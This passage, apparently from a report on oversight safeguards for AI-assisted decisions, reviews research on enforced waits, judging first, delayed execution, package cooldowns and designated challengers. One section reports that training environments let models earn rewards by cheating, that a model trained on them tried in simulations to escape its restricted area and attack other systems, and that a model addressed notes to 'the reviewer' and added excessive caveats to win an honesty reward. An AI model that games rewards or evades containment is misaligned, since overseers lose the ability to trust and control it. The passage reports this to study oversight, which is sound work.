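An earlier experiment had suggested that waiting is useful by itself. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that slowing down an algorithm's response helped people judge how accurate it was. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports online and in-person studies using simple visual recognition tasks. People followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithms responded slowly. In interviews, participants described using the wait to think about the task and to compare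 their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

This is a good result for a safeguard, because a general increase in suspicion would have reduced reliance on good algorithms too. But the effect on bad algorithms, which matters more for oversight, was the weaker of the two. A bad algorithm is also probably easier to notice than one bad answer from an algorithm that is usually right.

Rastogi and her colleagues varied how long people had to wait after seeing an AI's advice. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using facts such as study hours, absences and past failures. Participants practised on 15 students, learned that the AI was 85 percent accurate, and then judged 36 more students with its prediction in view. For eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. The students came in blocks of nine, with 10, 15, 20 or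 25 seconds for each student, and participants could not move on before the time ran out.

Over-reliance fell when people had more time. They rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10 percent of the time however long they had, so the extra time did not make them more suspicious in general.

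But the AI was also wrong on seven of those 28 cases, where the researchers hadn't reversed its prediction. It was right about 21 of all 36 students, or 58.3 percent. Even if every disagreement had been about one of those seven mistakes, participants would have accepted roughly 60 percent of them, and longer times made no visible difference. The researchers had chosen the reversed predictions so that people could see what was wrong with them. More time therefore seems to help reviewers catch an error only if they already know enough to recognise it.

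The experiment also doesn't quite test an enforced wait. Ten seconds was about the least anyone needed for the task, so part of the improvement may have come from no longer rushing people. That is different from slowing down someone who approves a request in two seconds because she wants to get on with her work. When the researchers asked how often people had used all the time available, only 15 of the 47 answered "frequently", and most of the others said "occasionally".

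A wait can also change what people think of the machine. Efendić and colleagues (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trust slow algorithms less. When a human forecaster takes a long time, people infer effort and expect a better forecast. They assume that prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't take its slowness as a sign of quality. Other studies have found the opposite. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that people can interpret a delay as a sign that a language model is deliberating. At 20 seconds, however, some participants lost patience, and one wondered whether the internet connection had failed. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes both accounts as common.

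Either reaction is a problem for an enforced wait, because it changes people's opinion of the advice when the quality of the advice has not changed. People who distrust a slow system will reject more of its good advice along with the bad, and people who take slowness for careful thought may accept more of its mistakes. In the carbohydrate experiment, a message said that the AI was processing the image, which invited people to judge the advice by the system's speed. An organisation could avoid this by honestly labelling the wait as time for the reviewer to look at the case.

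### Face matching with delayed advice

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report three preregistered experiments, for which they published their plans before collecting data. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. The AI was right about 92.5 percent of the pairs. None of the designs that delayed the AI's advice produced significantly better overall performance than showing it next to the faces from the start.

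In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's verdict and did so on about 27 percent of pairs. They tended to follow the verdict when they asked for it, probably because they were unsure. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct advice that would have helped them, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

In the second, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked on about 13 percent of pairs, apparently when they doubted the verdict, and were then less likely to follow it. This hurt their performance when the AI was right.

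The third experiment, with 86 people, tested judging first. Participants made a decision alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs, after which they could change their answer. The percentages that Kokje and her colleagues report can be converted into numbers of decisions:

| | Advice shown from the start | Judging first, advice on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI predictions that matched the final answer | 73 of 258 (28%) | 97 of 258 (38%) |
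| Right AI predictions rejected | 192 of 3,182 (6.0%) | 138 of 3,182 (4.3%) |
| Total errors | 265 of 3,440 (7.7%) | 235 of 3,440 (6.8%) |

Judging first made people better at using correct advice but worse on the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases the rule is supposed to help with. This happened because participants had reached 66 of the 97 wrong answers in the second column by themselves. Since their mistake matched the AI's, they saw no advice and got no second chance to think.

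Kokje and her colleagues are more positive about the design because participants who did see a wrong verdict usually kept their correct first answer, abandoning it in only 31 of 192 cases. But those 192 cases exclude everybody who made the AI's mistake on their own, while the column for immediate advice includes people who would have made it without the AI, so the comparison is biased in favour of judging first. Each block of 40 pairs of faces also had only three wrong predictions, so a few difficult pairs could have strongly affected the results.

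If cases go through without another look whenever the reviewer and the AI agree, a mistake that both make will pass unnoticed. Many organisations would be tempted to allow this, since these are the cases where judging first saves time, and the saving may be worth the risk.

Participants who saw a correct verdict that contradicted them kept their wrong answer 41 percent of the time. Those who switched to the right answer were less confident than those who had rightly refused to switch. A reviewer who has committed to an answer may therefore need more than just being told it is wrong to change it.

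Giving advice less often may make people take it more seriously. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people first made a prediction alone. They then responded much more strongly to an algorithm that advised them on some cases than to one that advised them on all. The scarcity of the advice may explain this, but so may the way the researchers presented the selective algorithm. Taking advice more seriously helps only if the algorithm withholds advice that is likely to be wrong.

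### Better judgement or just less acceptance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately to distinguish better judgement from general suspicion of advice. They tested three ways of presenting a language model's advice on 400 online participants. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They always answered alone first, then saw advice that could be right or wrong, and answered again.

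A control group saw the plain advice. Another group saw a reminder to verify it, and another saw coloured highlighting on words of which the model was unsure. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the conclusion for themselves, which makes this version the closest to cognitive forcing. In the logic questions, when the advice differed from a participant's first answer, people switched to it at these rates:

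| Version of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |

A first judgement may give little protection, since the control group's over-reliance was still 56 percent. These participants had already committed to an answer and could earn a bonus for getting it right, yet they gave it up for a wrong one more often than not. But the questions were difficult. Only 36 percent of first answers were right, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so many people had little reason to defend theirs.

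Leaving out the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced over-reliance, but they also appeared to reduce acceptance of good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between acceptance of right and wrong advice, which Bo and her colleagues used to measure how well people told the two apart. The ratio is an imperfect measure because it can rise when a person merely becomes more reluctant to accept any advice.

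In the jar task, no version significantly improved participants' ability to tell good advice from bad. Leaving out the final answer had the clearest effect. Acceptance, counted as any movement towards the advice, fell from 85 to 57 percent for bad advice and from 91 to 67 percent for good advice. Participants had to do a small calculation to find out what the model recommended, and some seem to have decided it was not worth the effort.

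The good result for the reminder does not show that a warning label is enough. It was the only significant improvement among a dozen comparisons, it appeared in one task, and each participant saw the reminder only four times. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on wrong chatbot answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they covered. In one of those experiments, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

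Bo and her colleagues also measured how long people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. Those who had to work out the answer took much longer, nearly twice as long as the control group on the jars. The reminder added hardly any time. Extra time on a screen is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is judging better. Confidence is also a poor guide. In the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice.

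All four groups answered before seeing the advice and none had to wait, so the comparison can't show what judging first or waiting achieves. It does show that making advice harder to use tends to lower acceptance of both good and bad advice. The carbohydrate experiment suggests the same. Park's studies and the 25-second condition in Rastogi's had more encouraging results, but in both, people could see a mistake if they looked carefully.

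### Friction for experts

Experts may need these rules too, even though they know what to look for. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the images for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Buçinca and her colleagues expect their results to apply to professionals, because there is ample evidence that experts also use mental shortcuts in critical decisions. Experts are also more likely than lay people to have the knowledge that makes extra time useful. Kokje and her colleagues note that regular practice and training do not make people more accurate at face matching, so a border officer's experience may offer less protection than a radiologist's.

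One objection to judging first and enforced waits is that the participants in the carbohydrate, student, face-matching and reliance experiments were lay people with little at stake. A professional who already examines each case before turning to the AI gains nothing from a rule that makes her do so, and a fixed wait delays her as much as it delays a colleague who clicks without reading. Someone who approves 100 requests a day would also lose 50 minutes to a 30-second wait on each. And if the AI is much more accurate than the expert, encouraging her to trust her own judgement may cause more mistakes than it prevents. Kokje and her colleagues think delayed advice is more suitable for high-risk work such as passport control and healthcare, but warn that when an algorithm greatly outperforms people, rejection of its correct advice becomes the bigger concern.

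A compromise is to impose friction on only some decisions. Buçinca and her colleagues suggest using it in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the outcome. Rastogi and her colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time among cases, assuming that extra time improves decisions only when the AI's confidence is low. The best policy is then to give the minimum time to cases where the AI is confident and divide the rest among the others. Suppose a reviewer has 6,000 seconds for 100 cases, an average of 60 seconds each. The AI is unsure about 20 of them, and every case needs at least 20 seconds. The 80 confident cases take 1,600 seconds, which leaves 4,400 seconds for the uncertain ones, or 220 seconds each.

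Rastogi and her colleagues tested a version of this policy that gave participants 25 seconds when the AI was uncertain and 10 when it was confident. Overall accuracy was about the same as under the other ways of dividing the time, but when participants could also see the AI's confidence, they became better at rejecting predictions that were both uncertain and wrong. The policy's weakness is that when the AI is confident but wrong, reviewers have less time to catch a mistake they are also less likely to suspect. The researchers therefore recommend keeping some review time even for confident cases.

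## Delayed execution and cooling-off periods

An enforced wait gives a reviewer time before she approves a decision, and delayed execution leaves time afterwards to cancel it.

Deleting an encryption key makes the data it protects permanently unreadable, so AWS, Amazon's cloud service, requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. The key stops working as soon as the period starts, so a program that still needs it gets an error while the customer can still cancel the deletion and recover the key. The customer can also set an alarm that reports any attempt to use the key.

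The wait is therefore a trial of the deletion, but it misses some uses. People can copy the public half of some keys and use it outside AWS to encrypt messages. They get no error or notice, the alarm can't detect them, and they may keep encrypting messages that nobody will be able to read. A company that opens an archive once a year would probably not trigger the alarm within 30 days either. AWS advises customers who aren't sure to disable the key instead, because they can re-enable it later.

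### Notice, cancellation, silence and emergencies

A waiting period does little good unless someone who would recognise a mistake knows the decision is pending. The person who approved the decision is a poor choice on her own, because she has already missed the mistake. If an AI agent schedules a database for deletion, the people who use the database are more likely to object than the manager who signed off the request. The right to cancel also does little good if only the approver has it. Giving it to more people will stop more mistakes but also more good decisions, which is under-reliance at a later stage. That does little harm if someone can schedule the deletion again, but a buyer could lose her house if a payment is cancelled.

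The designer must also decide what happens if nobody responds. At AWS, the deletion goes ahead. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* describes a similar default for US gun sales, in which the dealer may proceed if the federal background check is still unfinished after three business days. Alternatively, the decision can lapse unless someone confirms it, but this creates a second checkpoint at the end of the wait, with the same risk that people will confirm without looking. Lapsing makes sense when going ahead by mistake would do much more harm than starting again. It can suit an agent's plan to delete old files, but probably not a hospital's order for oxygen.

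A mandatory delay needs an exception for emergencies. Many tools that manage software packages, the ready-made components programmers download from public registries, now refuse new versions until they reach a minimum age, in case an attacker has tampered with them. But a new version may also fix a security hole that attackers are already using. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of these tools, GitHub's update service Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait. Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, is testing a rule that requires programmers to name the exact version they want early, and it records the choice.

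An exemption for one version leaves the waiting rule in force for the next. A standing exemption is riskier because people forget to remove it, and some tools create exemptions automatically. According to the release notes for *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, when pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, selects a version that is too new, its default mode adds that version to the exemption list and continues the installation. An organisation that wants to enforce the wait has to turn on strict mode.

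### How long to wait

The best length for a delay depends on the chance that someone finds the mistake in that time. In a simple model, people find mistakes at a constant rate of λ per day, so the chance that they have found a given mistake by day *T* is 1 − exp(−λ*T*). If λ is 0.5, the chance is 39 percent after one day, 63 percent after two and 97 percent after a week.

Suppose also that 1 percent of approved decisions are wrong, that each wrong one causes a loss of $500,000 if it takes effect, and that delaying any decision costs $1,000 a day. The expected cost of a decision is

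0.01 × 500,000 × exp(−0.5*T*) + 1,000*T* = 5,000 exp(−0.5*T*) + 1,000*T*.

The first term is the expected loss from mistakes that nobody finds in time, and the second is the cost of waiting. An extra day is worthwhile as long as it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. These changes are equal when 2,500 exp(−0.5*T*) = 1,000, which gives *T* = 2 ln 2.5, or about 1.8 days. With that delay, people catch 60 percent of the mistakes, and the expected cost falls from $5,000 to $3,833. Waiting a week would catch nearly all of them but would cost $7,151, more than not waiting.

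If nobody checks for mistakes during the delay, the discovery rate λ is zero and the expected cost is 5,000 + 1,000*T* dollars, so each day adds $1,000 and prevents nothing. With these figures, a delay is worthwhile only if λ is above 0.2, which means a chance of more than about 18 percent of finding a mistake on the first day.

| Discovery rate (λ per day) | Best delay | Mistakes caught | Expected cost per decision |
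|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | $5,000 |
| 0.2 | None | 0% | $5,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 days | 60% | $3,833 |
| 1 | 1.6 days | 80% | $2,609 |
| 2 | 1.2 days | 90% | $1,651 |

Doubling the discovery rate from 0.5 to 1 saves another $1,224 per decision, so it is worthwhile if the extra inspection costs less than that. At the lower rate, no change in the length of the delay can save as much. The best delay also gets shorter as inspection improves, because there are fewer mistakes left to find.

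The model leaves out the possibility that people may approve less carefully if they know someone can cancel later. Similarly, students in Skitka's experiment who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. The 1.8-day wait in the example has no net benefit once the error rate has risen from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

### Holding suspicious payments

The best delay also depends on how likely the decision is to be wrong. In the example, the best delay would be 6.4 days if the chance of error were 10 percent, and zero if it were 0.1 percent. This favours holding a few suspicious decisions over holding everything, as long as the organisation can identify them.

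British banks must normally credit a payment to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, but since October 2024 they have been able to hold it for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a third party has deceived the customer. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, says that the bank needs an objective, factual basis for its suspicion and that a payment being unusual is not enough. The bank should use the time to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and should hold the payment only as long as this takes.

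The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, and must refund any interest or charges she incurs as a direct result, such as a late fee on a credit card. The refund gives the bank a reason not to hold payments carelessly, but the bank doesn't have to compensate her for other losses, such as a missed investment. Some respondents asked the regulator what a bank should do if, after four days, it is still suspicious but has learned nothing new. The regulator answered that a delay does not change the grounds on which a bank may refuse a payment. The extra days therefore don't settle a case in which the bank finds no new information.

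*Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, an April 2026 discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), includes the option of a broader rule that would hold account-to-account transfers above 10,000 rupees for one hour. The Lokmat Times reports that customers could cancel during that hour and exempt trusted payees, and that the bank would have to ask for confirmation again if a transfer looked suspicious. Transfers above the threshold make up about 45 percent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 percent of the money lost, so the rule would exempt smaller payments while still covering nearly all the losses.

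Vixio's *India Considers Measures to Fight Rising Digital Payments Fraud* explains that the proposed one-hour delay is meant to weaken the fraudster's psychological hold on the victim, who may then change her mind. An hour seems short for an investigation. A company whose AI prepares payments could copy the threshold and the exemptions, but the delay would be less likely to change the mind of a clerk who approved a wrong invoice, because she is usually under no such pressure. She is more likely to cancel the payment if somebody phones the supplier. These rules show how banks can organise a delay, but not how much fraud it prevents.

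### Minimum ages for software packages

Package managers provide better evidence of how quickly people find a problem. An attacker who takes over a programmer's account can publish a harmful version of a popular package, and automated tools may install it in thousands of projects within minutes. Requiring new versions to reach a minimum age before installation gives other people time to discover the attack and remove the harmful version.

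The waits for software updates vary widely. *Package managers need to cool down* lists two hours for automatic updates to extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, three days by default in Dependabot, and 21 days for automatic upgrades from Snyk, a security company. Kochan, the lead maintainer of pnpm, gives its default as one day in *pnpm 11.0*. William Woodruff, who argued for such waits in November 2025, examined ten attacks and found that in eight of them the harmful version was available for less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked those eight.

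Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) describes an attack on axios, a software package with more than 100 million downloads a week. People discovered the harmful versions after roughly three hours, so waiting 12 hours before installing new releases would have avoided them. Datadog sells security software, but its account also covers the limits of waiting. Harmful code that does nothing at installation takes longer to find, and an attacker can program it to stay inactive until the usual wait is over.

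These figures don't fit the constant discovery rate in the model. At a constant rate that uncovers eight attacks in ten within a week, finding half of them would take three days, but people found the axios attack in three hours. People seem to find obvious attacks quickly and well-hidden ones slowly, so most of the benefit of waiting comes early, and a longer wait adds less than it would at a constant rate. If AI mistakes are similar, people will find the glaring ones during a short wait but may miss a subtle error in a contract even during a long one.

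Programmers don't appear to fine-tune how long they delay software updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects over ten months and found 135 that had adopted a delay. Of the general delays still in place at the end of that period, 64.3 percent were set to seven days, and fewer than one in ten configurations used a separate delay for any particular type of update. Warnings from automated security checkers had prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One such checker, zizmor, warns by default about any delay shorter than seven days, so many projects may have chosen seven days just to clear the warning. The study did not test whether the delays stopped any attacks.

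A more serious problem is that somebody has to find the attack during the wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait rely on others to install the new version first and suffer the harm. If everyone waited seven days, the attack might go unnoticed until the eighth. In *On dependency cooldowns*, the blogger insanitybit (2025) similarly objects that Woodruff's figures come from a period when few people waited and may not hold once waiting is standard.

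The objection holds when victims discover the attack, but automated scanners can examine a package before anyone uses it. The free-rider essay notes how good these scanners are becoming and proposes that the registry hold each new version for a few days, run the scanners and notify the package's maintainers. In most of these attacks the maintainers never authorised the release, so the notice could expose the attack immediately. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds new packages for two to ten days before moving them from its unstable branch to its testing branch.

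The free-rider problem is worse in AI oversight. Thousands of people may use the same package, and any of them can report a problem, but when a company's agent prepares to delete one of its databases, only that company is affected, and nobody else will check if its own staff don't. The evidence on packages applies more directly to things that many AI users share, such as the public instruction files that some people download to teach their agents new tasks.

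### Handgun waiting periods and consumer cooling-off rights

The strongest claims that waiting itself prevents harm come from research on guns. Some US states make buyers wait between purchasing a handgun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change in these state laws since 1970 and estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent. The study also used a natural experiment, a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a waiting period on some states but not others. According to *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017), that comparison showed a similar fall in homicides and a fall of about 6 percent in gun suicides.

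A later analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, found much smaller reductions. It estimated that, from the fifth year after a waiting-period law came into force, gun homicides were 0.99 times the level expected without the law, with a 95 percent interval from 0.87 to 1.14. That interval excludes a 17 percent reduction (0.83), so the 17 percent figure shouldn't be taken as settled. For gun suicides the estimate was 0.98, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.06, so the 6 percent reduction remains possible. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* likewise concludes that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides but that evidence on homicides is limited.

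Even a large effect from gun waiting periods would be weak evidence that delays improve AI review. A gun buyer who is angry or in despair may feel differently three days later, even if no one examines the purchase, but waiting doesn't correct a wrong figure in an AI's report. The comparison fits only reviewers who approve something in a hurry and later have second thoughts, and the gun studies don't show how often that happens.

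Consumer law applies the same idea to ordinary sales. Shoppers in the European Union, for example, have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. The cancellation rate can't show whether this right works, because a low rate could mean that most shoppers are satisfied or that many have forgotten they can withdraw. Counting cancelled AI decisions has the same problem, and seeded errors are again a better test. Shoppers can also examine the goods during the 14 days, whereas a reviewer who receives no new information has little reason to change her decision.

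### Anthropic's freeze in April 2026

A delay gives reviewers more time for each decision, but it doesn't let them review more decisions. If 100 decisions arrive each day and the staff can properly inspect 50, half of them will take effect without inspection whether the wait is two days or ten. A longer wait only adds to the number pending. To catch up, the organisation has to inspect faster or stop accepting new work for a while.

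Anthropic did both with its month-long freeze on changes to its training environments in April 2026. Besides the backlog of unchecked environments, it had discovered that some training runs had accidentally used a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company avoids this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

During the freeze, one group of staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. The flagged environments made up more than 10 percent of those in production, and their problems ranged from rewards a model could earn by cheating to tasks that didn't work.

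The pause had a high discovery rate because many people were looking for faults in something that had stopped changing. But the freeze had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same faults Anthropic would have found by assigning the same people to inspection without stopping changes, or by improving the review process alone. The count of flagged environments also can't show how many faults remained, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags. Anthropic suspects that its work on the environments prevented worse incidents than those it disclosed in July.

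To test how much harm such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, it tried to break out of its restricted area and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than any model Anthropic compared it with. In the terms of the earlier model, this is evidence that the loss from an undiscovered mistake can be large, but it doesn't show how much a freeze increases the chance of discovery.

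Anthropic handled a second pause differently. After the July incidents, it stopped using higher-risk environments with unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new automated monitor. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some of the environments were to stay out of use until someone had reviewed them manually. This requirement prevents the pause from ending without a review, which can happen when a pause ends on a fixed date. However, an overworked reviewer can keep a harmless environment out of use for months.

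A delay is less necessary when an organisation can undo the decision later. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and that it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company restored a copy of the model saved before this behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed training. It lost three days of training, but it had not needed to delay every earlier step as a precaution. Someone still had to notice the problem, and restoring a saved copy would not have reversed a payment the model had already sent or withdrawn a file it had already published.

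## Designated challengers

A delay prevents harm only if someone uses the time to look for mistakes. An organisation can appoint a challenger to do this. A reviewer who has stopped looking for problems in an AI's work then has to deal with the ones the challenger finds.

### Four kinds of challenger

Suppose a bank's AI recommends a £2 million loan. The lending committee can ask one of its members to act as devil's advocate and argue against the loan. The bank can also have an independent team examine the AI system, get a second opinion from another analyst, or prompt a different AI system to object. The usual arrangements differ in these ways:

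| | What the challenger receives | When they enter | What they produce | Must the decision-maker answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The proposal and the reasons for it | Before the group decides | The best case against the proposal | Only in discussion |
| Independent review team | Data, test results, internal documents and access to staff | Before first use, then at intervals | A written report | Often in writing |
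| Second opinion | The original case, preferably without the AI's answer | Before the final decision | Their own answer | Usually not |
| AI prompted to object | The proposal or the discussion so far | Whenever the software calls on it | A short objection | Usually not |

A decision-maker can ignore a challenge that she doesn't have to answer. The bank could require her to record which objections she accepted and why she rejected the others. This takes time, but it gives an auditor a written record to check.

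A devil's advocate objects to good and bad proposals alike, so only his arguments matter. But when someone has judged a case independently, her disagreement with the AI is itself evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 percent of yes-or-no cases, a colleague working without its answers is wrong in 20 percent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, she will disagree with 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes and with 190 of its 950 correct answers. When she disagrees, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 5 to about 17 percent. That is a good reason to look again, but a manager who always took her side in these disagreements would be wrong about five times in six.

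### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Management researchers have studied devil's advocacy since the 1970s, often alongside a related method called dialectical inquiry. As Richard Cosier explained, dialectical inquiry requires an alternative plan, while a devil's advocate need only criticise the existing one.

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which a group simply talks until it agrees. Groups of business students analysed a case and recommended what the company should do. Both methods led to better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept their decision and more eager to keep working together.

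Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to explain the advantage. They found that groups using either conflict method outperformed their average member, and concluded that these methods made fuller use of what each member could contribute. This is encouraging for AI oversight, where only one person in a meeting may have noticed that the AI's figure is wrong.

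Some findings conflict. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, pointed out that many early comparisons relied on one type of prediction exercise, and found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran companies in a simulation game. Dialectical inquiry left the companies better placed for the long term than either alternative, and participants were more satisfied with it, contrary to the 1986 result.

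Some experiments gave people an expert's plan, either alone or with a critique. This setup is closer to AI oversight, because an AI's recommendation also comes from a supposed expert. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than the expert's plan alone. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later described past research as favouring both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over unchallenged expert advice.

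However, these experiments mostly measured how well people solved one large problem. They don't show separately how often a critic saves people from a bad plan and how often he talks them out of a good one. A clerk with 100 approvals a day also can't debate each one, so devil's advocacy is better suited to a few large decisions, such as whether to let an AI system approve payments at all.

A dissenter's sincerity may also matter. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely held a minority view, and found that the sincere dissenters stimulated more thinking in the rest of the group. When groups look for information, they also tend to prefer whatever supports the choice they already favour. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement among members reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

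One likely reason is that everyone knows the devil's advocate is playing a part, so they can dismiss his arguments without convincing him. A group may also feel that listening to him proves it has considered the objections. An organisation can instead look for someone who really disagrees. If reviewers record their own judgements before seeing the AI's advice, the organisation can see who reached a different answer and ask that person to argue for it. A devil's advocate is more useful when no reviewer disagrees.

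### Second opinions on AI advice

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions in three preregistered experiments with online workers. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They saw an AI's answer beside each review, and the AI was right on 15 of the 20.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw an answer from another worker who had judged the review without the AI. The researchers chose these workers by how often they had agreed with the AI. The second opinions matched the AI's answer about 77 percent of the time for one group of participants, 51 percent for another and 30 percent for a third.

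Second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. Over-reliance fell by 0.26 standard deviations when the second opinions agreed with the AI most often and by 0.44 when they agreed least often. Under-reliance rose by 0.14 in the high-agreement group and 0.17 in the middle group. These rises were smaller than the falls in over-reliance, but participants saw three times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so they had more chances to under-rely. As with cognitive forcing, the trade-off would probably be worse with a more accurate AI.

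The least accurate second opinions reduced over-reliance the most. When the other workers agreed with the AI 30 percent of the time, they disagreed with it on about 14 of the 20 reviews, although it was wrong on only five. At least nine of those disagreements must have been mistaken, so these workers were right on at most 11 of the 20, little better than chance. An organisation that chose challengers only by how much they reduced over-reliance would therefore have chosen these workers.

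Most participants can't have read the reviews properly. Each review was at least 280 words long, so reading all 20 would take more than 20 minutes, but the median participant finished the whole experiment in under three minutes. They must have relied heavily on the answers on the screen, which makes them fair stand-ins for complacent reviewers but poor ones for people who examine the evidence. The significance tests also treated each person's decisions as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

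Still, the second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results. It also varied whether participants believed the second opinion came from a person or another AI, and this made no real difference. A second AI may therefore influence a reviewer as much as a colleague does, whether or not its opinion is good.

The third experiment had 336 participants, some of whom could ask for a second opinion. The results were much the same as before, except that decisions did not take longer. Lu and colleagues then compared the people who had asked at least once with similar people who had never seen a second opinion. Those who had asked accepted wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

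This is the most promising result of the three experiments, because people could save the second opinion for cases they doubted. But those who ask for one may already be more careful, and a complacent reviewer is unlikely to ask. Software could request a second opinion when the AI is unsure, although this would miss mistakes the AI makes confidently.

### AI systems prompted to object

A language model can easily object to every proposal, and it has no career to risk by doing so. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), for example, a group is choosing among job applicants, and the model is instructed to identify the current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. It must not invent facts or suggest which qualities matter most. In Cosier's terms, this is closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy, because the model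 has to name an alternative.

Once the model takes this role, it must argue for a rival even if the favourite is the best applicant. Its instructions also forbid it to reveal what type of intervention it is making. This secrecy may stop people from dismissing its argument as role-play, but they could also mistake a routine objection for a real warning.

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested a language-model devil's advocate in groups making decisions with an AI's recommendation. It challenged either the recommendation or the group's majority opinion, and in some versions people could discuss the objection with it. They found evidence that challenging the recommendation could help groups rely on the AI more appropriately, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. People usually did not feel that the devil's advocate added much to their workload. Challenging the recommendation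 rather than the majority makes sense, because if most of the group has already spotted the AI's mistake, a challenge to the majority is an argument for that mistake.

The result needs repeating with professionals. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used novices. They classified the effect of the interventions as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six.

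Some later work has examined whether an AI challenger can help people who are reluctant to disagree with their seniors. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said that the AI's objections had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior thought it better to save the energy if the outcome would be the same. The paper hypothesises that moderate challenge could improve decisions, while too much could overload people until they no longer want to use the system. This resembles what happens with approval prompts.

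*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes that the AI speak for people who hold a minority view, without identifying them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) considers both this kind of mediation and counterarguments from the model. Mediation gives the group a sincere objection and protects the person who made it. But the others may treat it as one more automatic objection if they don't know that a colleague believes it.

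### Effective challenge in banking

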